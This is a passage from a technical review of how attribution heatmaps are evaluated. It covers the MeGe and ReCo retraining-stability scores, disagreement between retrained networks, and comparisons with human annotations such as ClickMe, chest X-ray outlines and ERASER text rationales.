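The difference grows with the models' accuracy. If S⁼ held ten copies of each distance and S^≠ stayed the same, the standard score would still be 0.67, but the printed formulas would give 30/31, or 0.97. Fel and colleagues say their rates make ReCo independent of the model's accuracy, which is true of the standard rates but not of the printed ones.

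The paper's experiments probably used the standard rates. The paper describes ReCo as a maximum of balanced accuracy, a term for the standard version, and some of its reported scores would be very hard to get with the printed formulas. If the largest distance came from S^≠, a threshold just below it would give a printed score about equal to the share of distances in S⁼, which is high for accurate models. If the smallest distance came from S⁼, a threshold there would give at least the share in S^≠. A score near zero would therefore need the largest distance to come from S⁼ and the smallest from S^≠, yet the paper reports 0.02 for one method on ImageNet. Anyone implementing ReCo should use the standard rates and say so.

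### Should contradictory predictions have different maps?

One clear advantage of ReCo over MeGe is that it penalizes a fixed map that ignores the model. Such a map gets a perfect MeGe of 1, but its ReCo is 0 because all its distances are zero and no threshold can separate S⁼ from S^≠.

A slightly more elaborate fake method passes both tests. Suppose a method highlights the top left corner whenever the model predicts "cat" and the bottom right corner whenever it predicts "dog". Two models that are both right predict the same class, so their maps are identical, and if only one is right, their maps differ. Both scores are therefore 1, although the maps contain no information about the evidence the models used.

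Real methods might benefit from the same effect. Fel and colleagues don't specify whether each map explains the image's true class or the class the model predicted. If it explains the predicted class, the two maps behind every distance in S^≠ explain different classes, such as cat and dog, so we'd expect them to differ even if the models relied on similar evidence.

Two models can also contradict each other while using the same evidence. Suppose one bank's model approves a loan if an applicant's income score is above 0.49, and another's approves it if the score is above 0.51. The first model approves an applicant with a score of 0.50 and the second rejects them. Both models use only income, so a faithful method should give both the same map, but ReCo penalizes the method for doing so.

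Another problem is that S⁼ and S^≠ tend to contain different images. Easy images are mostly in S⁼, because nearly every model gets them right, while S^≠ contains mostly hard ones. If maps of hard images vary more from model to model, for instance because of clutter or a small object, ReCo will rise even if the contradictory predictions don't cause the extra variation. Comparing the two kinds of distance within the same image would remove this difference, at least for images that have both.

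### What happens when the models get worse

Fel and colleagues tested whether their scores fall when they damage the models. They used four image collections: CIFAR-10, 50 classes from ImageNet, satellite photographs (EuroSAT) and small greyscale pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They added random noise to 5%, 10% and 30% of a network's layers, and separately trained networks on data in which 5%, 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong. They used 175 models in total, including the undamaged ones.

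MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased, for every attribution method they tried. On ImageNet, they also computed a fidelity score, which compares the importance of randomly chosen pixels with the drop in the output when those pixels are set to zero. This score barely changed as the damage increased. They conclude that fidelity is necessary but not enough, since a map can accurately describe a model that decides erratically.

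This is a good reason to measure more than fidelity, but it isn't a defect in the fidelity score. If a damaged network relies on the wrong pixels, a faithful map should show those pixels, and its fidelity should stay high. The experiment shows that MeGe and ReCo respond to the quality of the model. It can't show how much they respond to the quality of the explanation, because it damaged the models but didn't change the attribution methods. Some of the drop in MeGe is unsurprising, since adding separate random noise to five networks makes them less alike. Fel and colleagues call the test necessary but not sufficient.

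### Scores for different attribution methods

On ImageNet, RISE scored 0.67 for fidelity, 0.66 for MeGe and 0.59 for ReCo. On the same measures, the plain gradient scored 0.47, 0.40 and 0.20, and SmoothGrad scored 0.48, 0.36 and 0.02. Grad-CAM was the only other method with good fidelity, but Fel and colleagues prefer RISE because of their MeGe and ReCo scores.

SmoothGrad scores low here even though it was the most stable method in Agarwal and colleagues' tests of input stability. Averaging over noisy copies of an image makes one network's explanations steadier, but it doesn't make two networks' explanations agree. The comparison with the plain gradient isn't quite fair, because Fel and colleagues take the absolute value of the plain gradient but keep the signs for SmoothGrad. The pixels on an object may matter to both networks even when brightening a given pixel raises one network's output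 and lowers the other's. That difference would lower SmoothGrad's score but not the plain gradient's.

The MeGe values also don't fit the stated distance, which is one minus the absolute Spearman correlation. That distance is at most 1, so MeGe can't be lower than 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. A MeGe of 0.40 requires a mean distance of 1.5, and 0.36 requires 1.78. Leaving out the absolute value would allow distances up to 2, but then 0.36 would mean an average correlation of −0.78, so retrained networks would rank the pixels in nearly opposite orders. On Fashion-MNIST the plain gradient scored 0.30, which is impossible even without the absolute value.

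The random baseline also suggests that the scale is different. Two random maps of a large image have a correlation close to zero, so random maps should have a MeGe of about 0.5 under the stated distance. The plain gradient's 0.40 would then be worse than random, yet Fel and colleagues report that every method beat their random baseline. They must have used another distance or rescaled this one. The order of the methods may still be right, but we can't convert the scores back into correlations or compare them with MeGe values from other software. Keeping the sign of the correlation is also safer in a new study, because a reversed ranking then counts as a change.

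The results for CIFAR-10 are more complete. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the grids differently. The first three columns of scores are for a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50 used for ImageNet, and the last is for a constrained kind of network described below:

| Method | Fidelity | MeGe | ReCo | ReCo, 1-Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
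| Grad-CAM++ | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Gradient | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.50 |

For the ResNet-18, ReCo ranks the methods in almost the same order as fidelity does, so it helps little in choosing between them on this dataset. MeGe is less closely related to fidelity. For example, Integrated Gradients has the third highest MeGe but the second lowest fidelity.

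Integrated Gradients and gradient times input both multiply by the input, and Fel and colleagues acknowledge that this raises their MeGe without improving the explanations. The effect is much larger on Fashion-MNIST, whose pictures have black backgrounds. Both methods have a MeGe of 0.90 there, while the plain gradient has 0.30.

RISE is at a disadvantage because its random masks add sampling noise to every comparison. Fel and colleagues used 4,000 masks for ImageNet and 1,000 for the other datasets, which may partly explain why RISE's MeGe was lower on CIFAR-10.

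### Networks with a limited slope

A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does:

$$|f(x_1) - f(x_2)| \le |x_1 - x_2|$$

Engineers can build this limit into a network by restricting the weights of each layer. Fel and colleagues trained such networks on CIFAR-10 and compared them with the ResNet-18. Both kinds had an accuracy of 78%, give or take 4 points. In the restricted networks, ReCo rose from 0.15 to 0.90 for SmoothGrad and from 0.15 to 0.81 for the plain gradient. It also rose for every other method except Grad-CAM++, for which it fell from 0.49 to 0.24. MeGe followed the same pattern.

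Limiting how steep a function is doesn't guarantee this result, because the gradient can still change direction suddenly. The function max(x₁, x₂) from the previous section is 1-Lipschitz, but its gradient flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) at a tie. The limit also doesn't directly ensure that two separately trained networks will have the same gradient. The improvement is therefore an experimental finding, and it may depend on details of the experiment.

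The networks differ in more than the limit on their slope. The 1-Lipschitz network has three convolutional layers and one output layer, while a ResNet-18 has 18 layers. Small networks might have more consistent maps with or without the limit. A ResNet-18 can also do far better than 78% on CIFAR-10, so the one in this comparison is unusually weak. A fairer test would compare the small network trained with and without the limit.

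The table contains some evidence that the networks themselves came to agree more. RISE doesn't use gradients, and its ReCo rose from 0.52 to 0.84, so cleaner gradients can't explain all of the improvement. But the gains for the plain gradient and SmoothGrad were about twice as large, and Grad-CAM hardly changed. Grad-CAM++ got worse, which is hard to explain if the only change were that the 1-Lipschitz networks agreed more about which parts of an image matter.

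### Equally accurate models can use different evidence

MeGe penalizes differences between two correct models' maps, but sometimes the maps should differ because the models use different features. Suppose that x₁ measures the snow in a photograph and x₂ measures how wolf-like the muzzle is, and that the two are equal for every photograph we have. One network learns f(x) = x₁ and another learns f(x) = x₂. They give the same output for every photograph, but the correct gradient map is (1, 0) for the first and (0, 1) for the second. A method that reports (0.5, 0.5) for both gets a perfect MeGe even though its map is wrong for both networks.

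The main question about retraining stability is how often this happens in practice. In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove that there is almost no limit to how much the gradients of two classifiers can differ when both give every input the same label. For any two-class classifier and any unrelated function g that is continuous, bounded and made of smooth pieces, there is another classifier that assigns the same labels but has the gradient of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

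Suppose g always lies between −1 and 1. We can construct a new function by adding 2 to g wherever the original classifier answers "yes" and subtracting 2 wherever it answers "no". The new function is positive for every "yes" and negative for every "no", so it gives the same labels as the original classifier. Adding a constant doesn't change a slope, so the new function has the same gradient as g except near the boundary, where its value has to cross zero.

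This proves that such classifiers exist, not that training produces them, so Black and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets. Some networks differed only in their random starting weights and others only in one missing training example. For each test point, they compared the five features with the largest gradients. As a baseline, they compared the top five features for different points in the same network:

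| Dataset | Different points, same network | Same point, different starting weights | Same point, one training example removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

On German Credit, two networks with different starting weights shared just over one of their top five features for the same applicant. On Seizure, a medical diagnosis dataset, two such networks' maps for the same point were no more alike than one network's maps for two unrelated points. On Adult, the networks shared about four of their top five features.

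The experiment in the last column removes a single example, which makes it the closest of these experiments to the original idea from learning theory. The maps mostly stayed the same on three of the datasets, but on German Credit they lost about half of their top five features. Changing the starting weights affected the maps more on all five datasets. This matters for MeGe because an experiment that changes both the folds and the starting weights might mostly measure the effect of the weights.

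Some of the disagreement between explanations comes from networks that make different predictions. On German Credit, at least two of the sampled networks with different starting weights gave different predictions for 57% of test points. Fel and colleagues' procedure handles this better because MeGe counts only pairs in which both models are right. Black and colleagues also used only plain gradients, so their results don't show whether the networks relied on different features overall or just had different slopes at those points.

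### Blaming the model or the method

In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021) argue that the instability comes from the models. They trained networks repeatedly on handwritten digits and on 77,483 chest X-rays labelled for edema, a build-up of fluid. Between runs, they changed only the random seed, the order of the training data or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training). They explained the networks with SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

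Their consistency score is based on a classifier's accuracy rather than on a distance. They train a simple classifier to guess which of two networks a map came from. If its accuracy is M, the consistency for that pair of networks is 1 − 2|M − 0.5|. The score is 1 when the classifier guesses at chance and 0 when it guesses perfectly. With SHAP, the chest X-ray networks had an average consistency of 0.33, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 83%.

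The paper's headline comparison sets this 33% against 94% for support vector machines (SVMs), an older kind of classifier, but the SVMs were trained on digits, not X-rays. Single networks scored between 0 and 7% on the digits, so the gap on the same data is wider. Some gap is to be expected, because training an SVM means solving a problem with a single best solution. Changing the seed or the order of the data should therefore hardly matter. Watson and colleagues didn't change which examples the SVMs trained on, so the 94% doesn't show how SVMs would score on a test like MeGe.

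Consistency can also be low when the maps are very similar. If one network's maps always gave a corner pixel 0.001 more importance than the other's, a classifier could learn to tell them apart perfectly, and the consistency would be 0 even though the heatmaps looked identical. Conversely, two networks could highlight different parts of every image without either showing a recognisable pattern. The classifier would then do no better than chance, and the consistency would be high. The 33% is therefore not comparable with a correlation or an overlap.

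To decide whether the networks or the explanations were at fault, Watson and colleagues measured the explanations' infidelity and sensitivity, two scores from Yeh and colleagues. Both correlated only weakly with consistency (0.4 and −0.3). They reason that if the explanations are faithful to the models, the inconsistency must come from the models. But weak correlations don't establish that the explanations are faithful. Their other evidence is more direct because it doesn't use attribution maps. They compared the internal layers of digit networks trained with different seeds and found that the final layers were very similar but the middle layers were not. The networks reached similar answers through different intermediate steps, though these steps could still start from the same pixels.

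More recently, Bensmail (2026; first version December 2025) looked for structure in the disagreement in *EvoXplain*. She trained 200 networks on each of five splits of the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For each network, she averaged the SHAP maps of people near the decision boundary. She then used a clustering algorithm to check whether the 200 averages formed separate groups, which she calls explanatory basins.

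In all five splits, the algorithm found two groups of networks. We estimate from the paper's entropy figures that the smaller group held between about 34% and 41% of the networks. Accuracy was about 85% throughout and varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points between networks. In one example, a network from each group gave the same person a probability of 0.500, but capital gains counted strongly against a high income in one map and only weakly in the other. On a breast cancer dataset, the networks formed a single group.

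This is a useful example of equal predictions with different explanations, but the evidence for two distinct groups is weaker. Bensmail accepts a split when its silhouette score, which measures how well separated the groups are, passes a threshold. The scores on Adult ran from 0.41 to 0.57, but cutting a line of evenly spread points in half gives a score of about 0.63, even though there is no gap between the halves. The same method also found two "basins" in a logistic regression on the breast cancer data, where the maps changed continuously as she varied a single setting. The explanations of the Adult networks might also vary continuously.

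The groups may also be close together. The results table lists mean cosine similarities between 0.916 and 1.000, with no explanation of what they compare. If they compare the maps of the two groups, those maps point in nearly the same direction. Bensmail doesn't claim that the groups are the networks' true mechanisms, and she allows that they may partly reflect limitations of SHAP. One could check directly by changing the capital gains figure given to both networks and seeing whether one prediction moves more than the other.

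### Scoring a model and a method together

One reply to this objection is that MeGe and ReCo were meant to grade a training procedure and an attribution method together, not the method by itself. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) presents the measure as a way to find the models that offer the best explanations. On this view, a low MeGe from a faithful method is useful because it indicates that the training procedure leaves the choice of evidence partly to chance, so we can't learn much about the next model from the explanation of any one.

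The reply works well for the 1-Lipschitz experiment, which keeps the attribution method the same and changes the network. It works less well when Fel and colleagues use the same scores to choose between RISE and Grad-CAM, because the networks stay the same and a method can get a higher MeGe because its explanations miss real differences between them. They address this by checking fidelity first and treating MeGe and ReCo as informative only for methods that score well on it. That is sensible, but the result is then only as reliable as the fidelity test.

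Another response is to combine several networks. Black and colleagues averaged the maps of 5 to 20 networks and found that the averages were much more alike than the maps of single networks, and that adding networks increased the agreement. In the wolf example, averaging (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives (0.5, 0.5). This is the correct gradient for a combined model that averages the two outputs, because that model uses the snow and the muzzle equally, but it is wrong for each of the original networks. Bensmail calls an average that matches no individual model a "ghost explanation". Averaging maps is therefore a good way to get stable explanations if the combined model is also the one deployed, but it is misleading if a single network is deployed.

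Whether stability under retraining matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who wants to know why a deployed network misread an X-ray needs a map that is faithful to that network, regardless of what another network would have done. But a bank that retrains its credit model every month might tell an applicant in March to pay off a credit card, then reject her again in April because of the length of her employment. Both explanations may be faithful to their models, but the March advice is of little use to her.

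## Scoring heatmaps against human explanations of images

Researchers measure human agreement by comparing an attribution map with image regions that people drew, clicked on or looked at, whereas stability scores compare maps with one another. The result depends on which kind of human data they collected, because each kind measures something different.

### What people mark

| What people provide | Question it answers |
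|---|---|
| A box or outline around an object | Where is the object? |
| An outline of an organ, such as the lungs | Where could the evidence reasonably be? |
| An expert's outline of a disease | Where is the abnormality? |
| Eye movements | Where did a person look while deciding? |
| Clicks on the useful parts, or parts uncovered one at a time | Which parts does a person think they need? |

An outline of a dog includes its belly and tail, even if most people would recognise the dog from its face. A heatmap scored against that outline can lose points for highlighting only the face, although a person might also have marked the face as the reason for the label.

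*Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* compares heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the lungs. This can expose a network that relies on a letter printed at the edge of the X-ray. But it is a weaker test than comparing heatmaps with outlines of the infection, because a heatmap that highlights healthy lung tissue scores as well as one that highlights the infection.

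*REFLACX, a dataset of reports and eye-tracking data* contains radiologists' eye movements and the ellipses they drew around abnormalities in chest X-rays. The two can differ because radiologists also look at places where they find nothing wrong.

ClickMe comes closer to collecting human rationales. In this online game, a player marks the parts of a photograph that seem important for recognising the object. The game copies those parts onto a blank canvas, and a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The importance of a pixel is the probability that players click it. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) describes the partner in ClickMe as a neural network, whereas an earlier game, Clicktionary, paired two people. ClickMe covers 196,499 images from ImageNet, and Clicktionary covers 200.

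Using a network as the partner made the larger collection practical, but players may have learned to click what helps the network instead of what they need themselves. Some evidence suggests this isn't a serious problem. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that different people's maps are highly consistent, and that the marked parts help people recognise objects more than parts that are merely eye-catching.

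People have made similar maps by sharpening parts of a blurred photograph until they could answer a question about it. These maps depend on the question, so the same photograph needs different maps for "What is the man holding?" and "Is it raining?".

### Four ways to calculate agreement

The pointing game uses only the highest point of the attribution map. If that pixel is inside the human mask, the map scores a hit. The hit rate over N images is

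$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_i$$

where hᵢ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If every mask covers 40% of its image, a random map has an expected hit rate of 40%. A method that scores 55% has then achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement over chance, since (0.55 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.25.

A second score is the share of the map's total importance that falls inside the mask G:

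$$\text{share inside} = \frac{\sum_{j \in G} a_j}{\sum_j a_j}$$

Here aⱼ is the importance of pixel j. The formula works only with non-negative values, so researchers must either drop the negative ones or take absolute values, and the choice can change the result.

Intersection over union (IoU) turns the map into a yes-or-no mask by keeping only the pixels whose importance is at least a threshold τ. It then divides the area that the two masks share by the area that at least one of them covers:

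$$\text{IoU}(\tau) = \frac{|A_\tau \cap G|}{|A_\tau \cup G|}$$

A low IoU can mean that the heatmap missed part of the human mask or that it covered area outside it. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference* distinguishes these errors by also dividing the overlap by the area of the human mask and by the area of the thresholded map.

ClickMe maps have graded values instead of a sharp edge, so researchers usually compare heatmaps with them using Spearman rank correlation. This measure needs no threshold, but background pixels can dominate the score, as they can when we compare two attribution maps.

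The scores can conflict even on a tiny image. Suppose the image is a strip of ten pixels and the human mask covers the middle four. A peaked map gives those four pixels 0.4, 1.0, 0.4 and 0.4, and gives the other six 0.1 each. A patchy map gives 1 to two pixels inside the mask and two outside it, and 0 to the rest. A uniform map gives 1 to every pixel.

| Score | Peaked map | Patchy map | Uniform map |
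|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, breaking ties at random | Hit | 50% chance of a hit | 40% chance of a hit |
| Share inside the mask | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| IoU at a threshold of 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| IoU at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The peaked map is clearly the best match on the first three scores but ranks last on the fourth, where the uniform map ranks first despite containing no information. The uniform map's fourth score equals the share of the image that the mask covers, so an IoU of 0.40 may be excellent for a small tumour and worthless for a large dog.

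Results from different collections are hard to combine. *Saliency-Bench* applies the pointing game and mean IoU to eight sets of annotated images, including cancer scans, pets and human actions. The range of subjects is useful, but averaging a method's scores across the sets would mix targets that differ in size and were marked to answer different questions.

### Threshold bias

In the strip example, squaring every number in the peaked map would not change the ranking of the pixels. But the values of 0.4 would become 0.16, so the IoU at a threshold of 0.3 would drop from 1.00 to 0.25. With a fixed threshold, a method's score therefore depends partly on how it scales its numbers.

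Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured this effect with seven methods on 500 images of skin lesions, using a network trained to recognise melanoma. These are the IoU scores for five of them (XRAI adds up Integrated Gradients over regions of the image):

| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 |
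| Grad-CAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, although its score is the same at all three. Its maps probably contained only two values, in which case every threshold would select the same patches.

Aksoy calculates the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 and uses the area under the resulting curve as the score. This avoids choosing one threshold, but squaring a map's values would still change its score. The calculation also doesn't divide the area by the width of the range, 0.9, so LIME's constant IoU of 0.157 becomes a score of 0.141. Aksoy presents this as a 10% difference between the new score and the old one, but it results only from the missing division, which doesn't affect the order of the methods.

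A larger problem is that the study has no uniform map as a control. The lesions that Aksoy classes as large each cover at least 14.4% of the image, so a map that marked the whole image at every threshold would score at least 0.9 × 0.144, or 0.13. Three of the seven methods, all versions of Integrated Gradients, scored between 0.087 and 0.121 on these lesions, which is worse than a map that contains no information. Their maps may still be faithful, because a network can recognise a large lesion from a small part of it, but we can't tell from the score.

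We can avoid the scaling problem by keeping only the highest-valued pixels in each map, as many as the human mask contains. In the strip example, that is four pixels. The peaked map then scores 1.00 and the patchy map 0.33, whether or not we square the values.

### Blurring and centred objects

Blurring a map can improve its score without changing the network. Suppose a strip of eight pixels has the map (0, 1.0, 0, 0, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0), and the object covers the three pixels with a value of 0.6. The highest point is outside the object, so the map scores a miss in the pointing game. If we replace each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, the isolated 1.0 drops to 0.33 while the middle of the object stays at 0.6, so the map now scores a hit. This is an improvement if the isolated pixel was noise, but if the network relied on that pixel, blurring has hidden its importance.

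Blurring a heatmap also tends to raise its rank correlation with human maps, because an average of many people's clicks is smooth, while a raw gradient map is grainy, with high and low values side by side. A fair comparison of methods should therefore blur every map by the same amount or report results at several levels of blur.

Photographers tend to centre their subject, which also helps any method that favours the middle of the frame. Suppose we mark the middle four pixels of every ten-pixel strip without looking at the image. If the object fills exactly those pixels in seven strips out of ten, our IoU for those strips is 1.00. If it fills the leftmost four pixels in the other three, our IoU there is 1/7, or 0.14, and the average over all ten is 0.74. An attribution method that scored 0.70 would do worse than this fixed mask, though its score would look good without the comparison.

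The average of a collection's human maps is a better blob for that collection, because it also captures any other habits that the photographers and annotators share. Another control is to pair each attribution map with the human map of a different image. If the score barely drops, most of the agreement did not depend on the particular image.

### The human ceiling

People don't agree perfectly with one another, so we shouldn't expect a network's map to agree perfectly with theirs. Studies that use ClickMe divide the average correlation between the network's maps and the human maps by the correlation between people:

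$$\text{alignment} = \frac{\text{mean correlation between network and people}}{\text{mean correlation between people}}$$

The alignment score is the correlation divided by the human ceiling. A correlation of 0.30 gives an alignment of 0.50 if the ceiling is 0.60, but only 0.33 if the ceiling is 0.90, so a paper should also report the original correlation.

To estimate the ceiling, Fel, Felipe and colleagues split the players into two random halves, averaged the maps within each half and correlated the two averages. They repeated this 1,000 times and got a mean correlation of 0.66.

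This ceiling is probably too low, because it comes from comparing averages over half of the players, which are noisier than the average over all players used to score the network's map. If the disagreement between the halves is random noise, a standard correction raises the correlation from 0.66 to about 0.80 for two full-sized groups. A network that matched the underlying human map exactly would then have a correlation of about √0.80, or 0.89, with the measured average. Using 0.89 instead of 0.66 as the ceiling would lower every network's alignment score by about a quarter without changing the networks' ranking.

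The highest score we can expect from a heatmap also depends on what it is meant to highlight. In REFLACX, radiologists' boxes around the heart and lungs had an average IoU of about 0.92 with one another. We can't use that figure as the limit for small or blurry abnormalities, because experts disagree about their edges.

### More accurate networks matched people less

Fel, Felipe and colleagues used ClickMe to test whether networks come to rely on the same parts of an image as people do as the networks get better at recognising objects. They compared 84 networks, including ordinary convolutional networks, transformers and networks trained to withstand misleading changes to their inputs. They made all the heatmaps with the plain gradient because it works on every network and has no settings to tune.

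DenseNet121 was the best-aligned network, with an alignment of 38%, which is a correlation of about 0.25. Among more accurate networks, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNext, the most accurate at 85.8%, had an alignment of only 22%, no better than that of BagNet33, which was 63% accurate. The smaller Clicktionary collection showed a similar trade-off. People tended to mark animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel, while the networks' maps included more of the surroundings.

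Fel and colleagues also included an appropriate control, the average ClickMe map, which is the same for every image. Only 42 of the 84 networks produced heatmaps that predicted what people marked better than this average map did.

The trade-off could have two causes. More accurate networks may rely on different parts of the image, or their gradients may have become noisier. The second explanation is plausible because the plain gradient was among the less faithful methods in the tests of MeGe and ReCo. Researchers could test it by blurring or shrinking every network's maps by the same amount before comparing them with the human maps. If the trade-off remained, fine noise would be a less likely explanation, although the gradient could still be failing in other ways.

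An experiment without attribution maps provides better evidence that the networks themselves differ from people. Fel and colleagues showed 199 people images with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. Each person had 550 milliseconds to decide whether an image contained an animal. The networks did the same task, and again the more accurate ones tended to be less like people in how their performance improved as more pixels appeared. BagNet33 matched people best, but that may be because it adds up evidence from small patches, so hiding the rest of the image affects it less than other networks.

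More recent work supports the trade-off. Linsley, Feng and Serre compared hundreds of networks, some of which were as accurate as people on ImageNet. Alignment with ClickMe peaked at a ResNet-50 trained on images altered to fool it, and dropped sharply among more accurate networks. More accurate networks also predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' visual cortex better, but only up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, after which predictions got worse. This comparison doesn't use attribution maps either, so noisy gradients can't explain the decline.

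The numbers in the two papers may not be directly comparable, because Linsley and colleagues used smoothed gradients, while the 2022 paper mentions smoothing only for its pictures. Linsley and colleagues also state that the best network captured about 50% of the variance in human maps. If that figure is an alignment score like the one above, the network captured closer to 25% of the variance, because the share of variance is the square of the correlation.

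The networks in these comparisons differ in architecture, size and training data as well as accuracy. Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, kept the first three fixed and changed only what the network learned to do. They varied this on a scale from 0, where the network learned only to classify images, to 1, where it learned only to model what images look like. Alignment with ClickMe was highest at 0.3.

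The low score at 1 is unsurprising, since that network never learned the classes its maps were supposed to explain. The difference between 0 and 0.3 is more informative because both networks learned to classify. It shows that alignment depends on the training objective even when the architecture stays the same. But Chang Ortega and colleagues describe the maps at 0 as diffuse and fragmented, so some of the improvement may again come from cleaner gradients.

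Thomas Serre co-wrote all three papers, and all three use the ClickMe data from his group. A test by another group, with several attribution methods for each network, would be more convincing. It would also help to know which image features the accurate networks use. Fel and colleagues suggest that some of the gains in accuracy come from shortcuts in ImageNet. If so, a low score could mean that the map correctly shows a shortcut.

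### Chest X-rays and the radiologist benchmark

Medical images are a more demanding test because an expert can outline the disease itself. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* describes a study by Saporta, Rajpurkar, Lungren and colleagues (2022), who tested seven attribution methods on ten conditions that doctors commonly diagnose from chest X-rays. They concluded that heatmaps may not be ready for clinical use.

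The study's dataset, CheXlocalize, contains radiologists' outlines for 234 validation and 668 test images. Saporta and colleagues set a human benchmark by scoring a radiologist's answers against these outlines. This benchmark is more useful than a perfect score of 1 because it shows how hard each condition is for a person to locate.

Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, used the same benchmark to test a new kind of network. MedicalPatchNet cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, scores each patch separately and averages the results. The patch scores themselves serve as the attribution map. The paper compares it with an ordinary network explained by Grad-CAM. The two networks were about equally accurate on the ten conditions, and these are some of their hit rates:

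| Condition | Radiologist | Grad-CAM | MedicalPatchNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.972 | 0.376 | 0.269 |
| Consolidation (filled air spaces in the lung) | 0.510 | 0.516 | 0.482 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 1.000 | 0.195 | 0.794 |
| Support devices, such as tubes | 0.933 | 0.272 | 0.668 |
| Mean of all ten conditions | 0.814 | 0.376 | 0.485 |

The mean combines results that differ widely between conditions. Grad-CAM did as well as the radiologist on consolidation but far worse on cardiomegaly. The figures for pneumothorax are very uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.50 to 1.00 for MedicalPatchNet and 0 to 0.50 for Grad-CAM.

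Part of the gap for cardiomegaly comes from how radiologists mark it. Wienholt and colleagues point out that radiologists often outline the whole heart, whereas a network may need only the heart's edges to judge its size. A heatmap that highlights an edge can easily have its highest point just outside the outline.

MedicalPatchNet makes a diagnosis by averaging the scores of an image's patches, so its map shows exactly how much each patch contributes. Yet the highest point of the map missed the radiologists' outline about half the time. Patch size may explain some of these misses, but others probably mean that the network's strongest evidence was outside the disease. A map can therefore have a low hit rate even when it correctly shows what the network relied on.

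The IoU results depend on which cases are averaged. Saporta and colleagues included only cases where the disease was present and the method marked something. By that rule, Grad-CAM scored 0.227 and the better version of MedicalPatchNet's map scored 0.168. Wienholt and colleagues added cases where the method marked a disease that was absent or marked nothing when it was present, all of which have an IoU of zero. MedicalPatchNet then scored 0.069 and Grad-CAM 0.052.

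The wider average penalises false alarms, which matters to a doctor, but it also mixes the quality of the map with the accuracy of the diagnosis. If we treat each average as a single pool of cases, the method marked a disease that was present in about 41% of MedicalPatchNet's cases and 23% of Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM outlined those diseases better but had more zeros in its average. A paper should report both figures and the number of cases behind each.

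Wienholt and colleagues warn against using either score to decide which method explains a network best. They imagine a network that detects fractures only by reading the "L" or "R" printed on the X-ray. A method that highlights bones at random would sometimes hit a fracture, and so would score higher than a method that correctly highlights the letter.

Their own results include a similar case, an X-ray in which the network wrongly diagnosed a pneumothorax. All four kinds of map highlighted a chest tube, which doctors use to treat that condition. The maps exposed a shortcut, but because there was no pneumothorax to outline, the hit rate excluded this image and the wider IoU average counted it as zero.

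## Scoring word importance against human explanations of text

Human rationales are easier to collect for text than for images, because people can highlight the words or sentences that support a label. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) put seven such collections into one format and proposed three scores for comparing them with a model's explanations. The scores are still in use, and *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents them as measures of plausibility for language models.

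### What annotators are told to mark

| Collection | Task | Share of the text marked |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Did a treatment in a clinical trial raise, lower or not affect an outcome? | 1.4% |
| BoolQ | Answer a yes-or-no question from a Wikipedia article | 7.1% |
| Movie Reviews | Is the review positive or negative? | 7.5% |
| MultiRC | Is this answer to a question about a passage true? | 18.5% |
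| FEVER | Does a text support or refute a claim? | 21.6% |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence imply another, contradict it or neither? | 25.6% |
| CoS-E | Answer a multiple-choice question using common sense | 27.1% |

Annotators can mark enough evidence to justify the label, or all the evidence in the text. The original Movie Reviews annotators didn't have to mark all of it. When people marked all the evidence in 50 reviews, the share of words marked rose from 7.5% to 19.1%. If a method highlighted exactly that 19.1%, and it included all the original marks, only 39% of the highlighted words would count as correct against the original marks, even though all of them are evidence.

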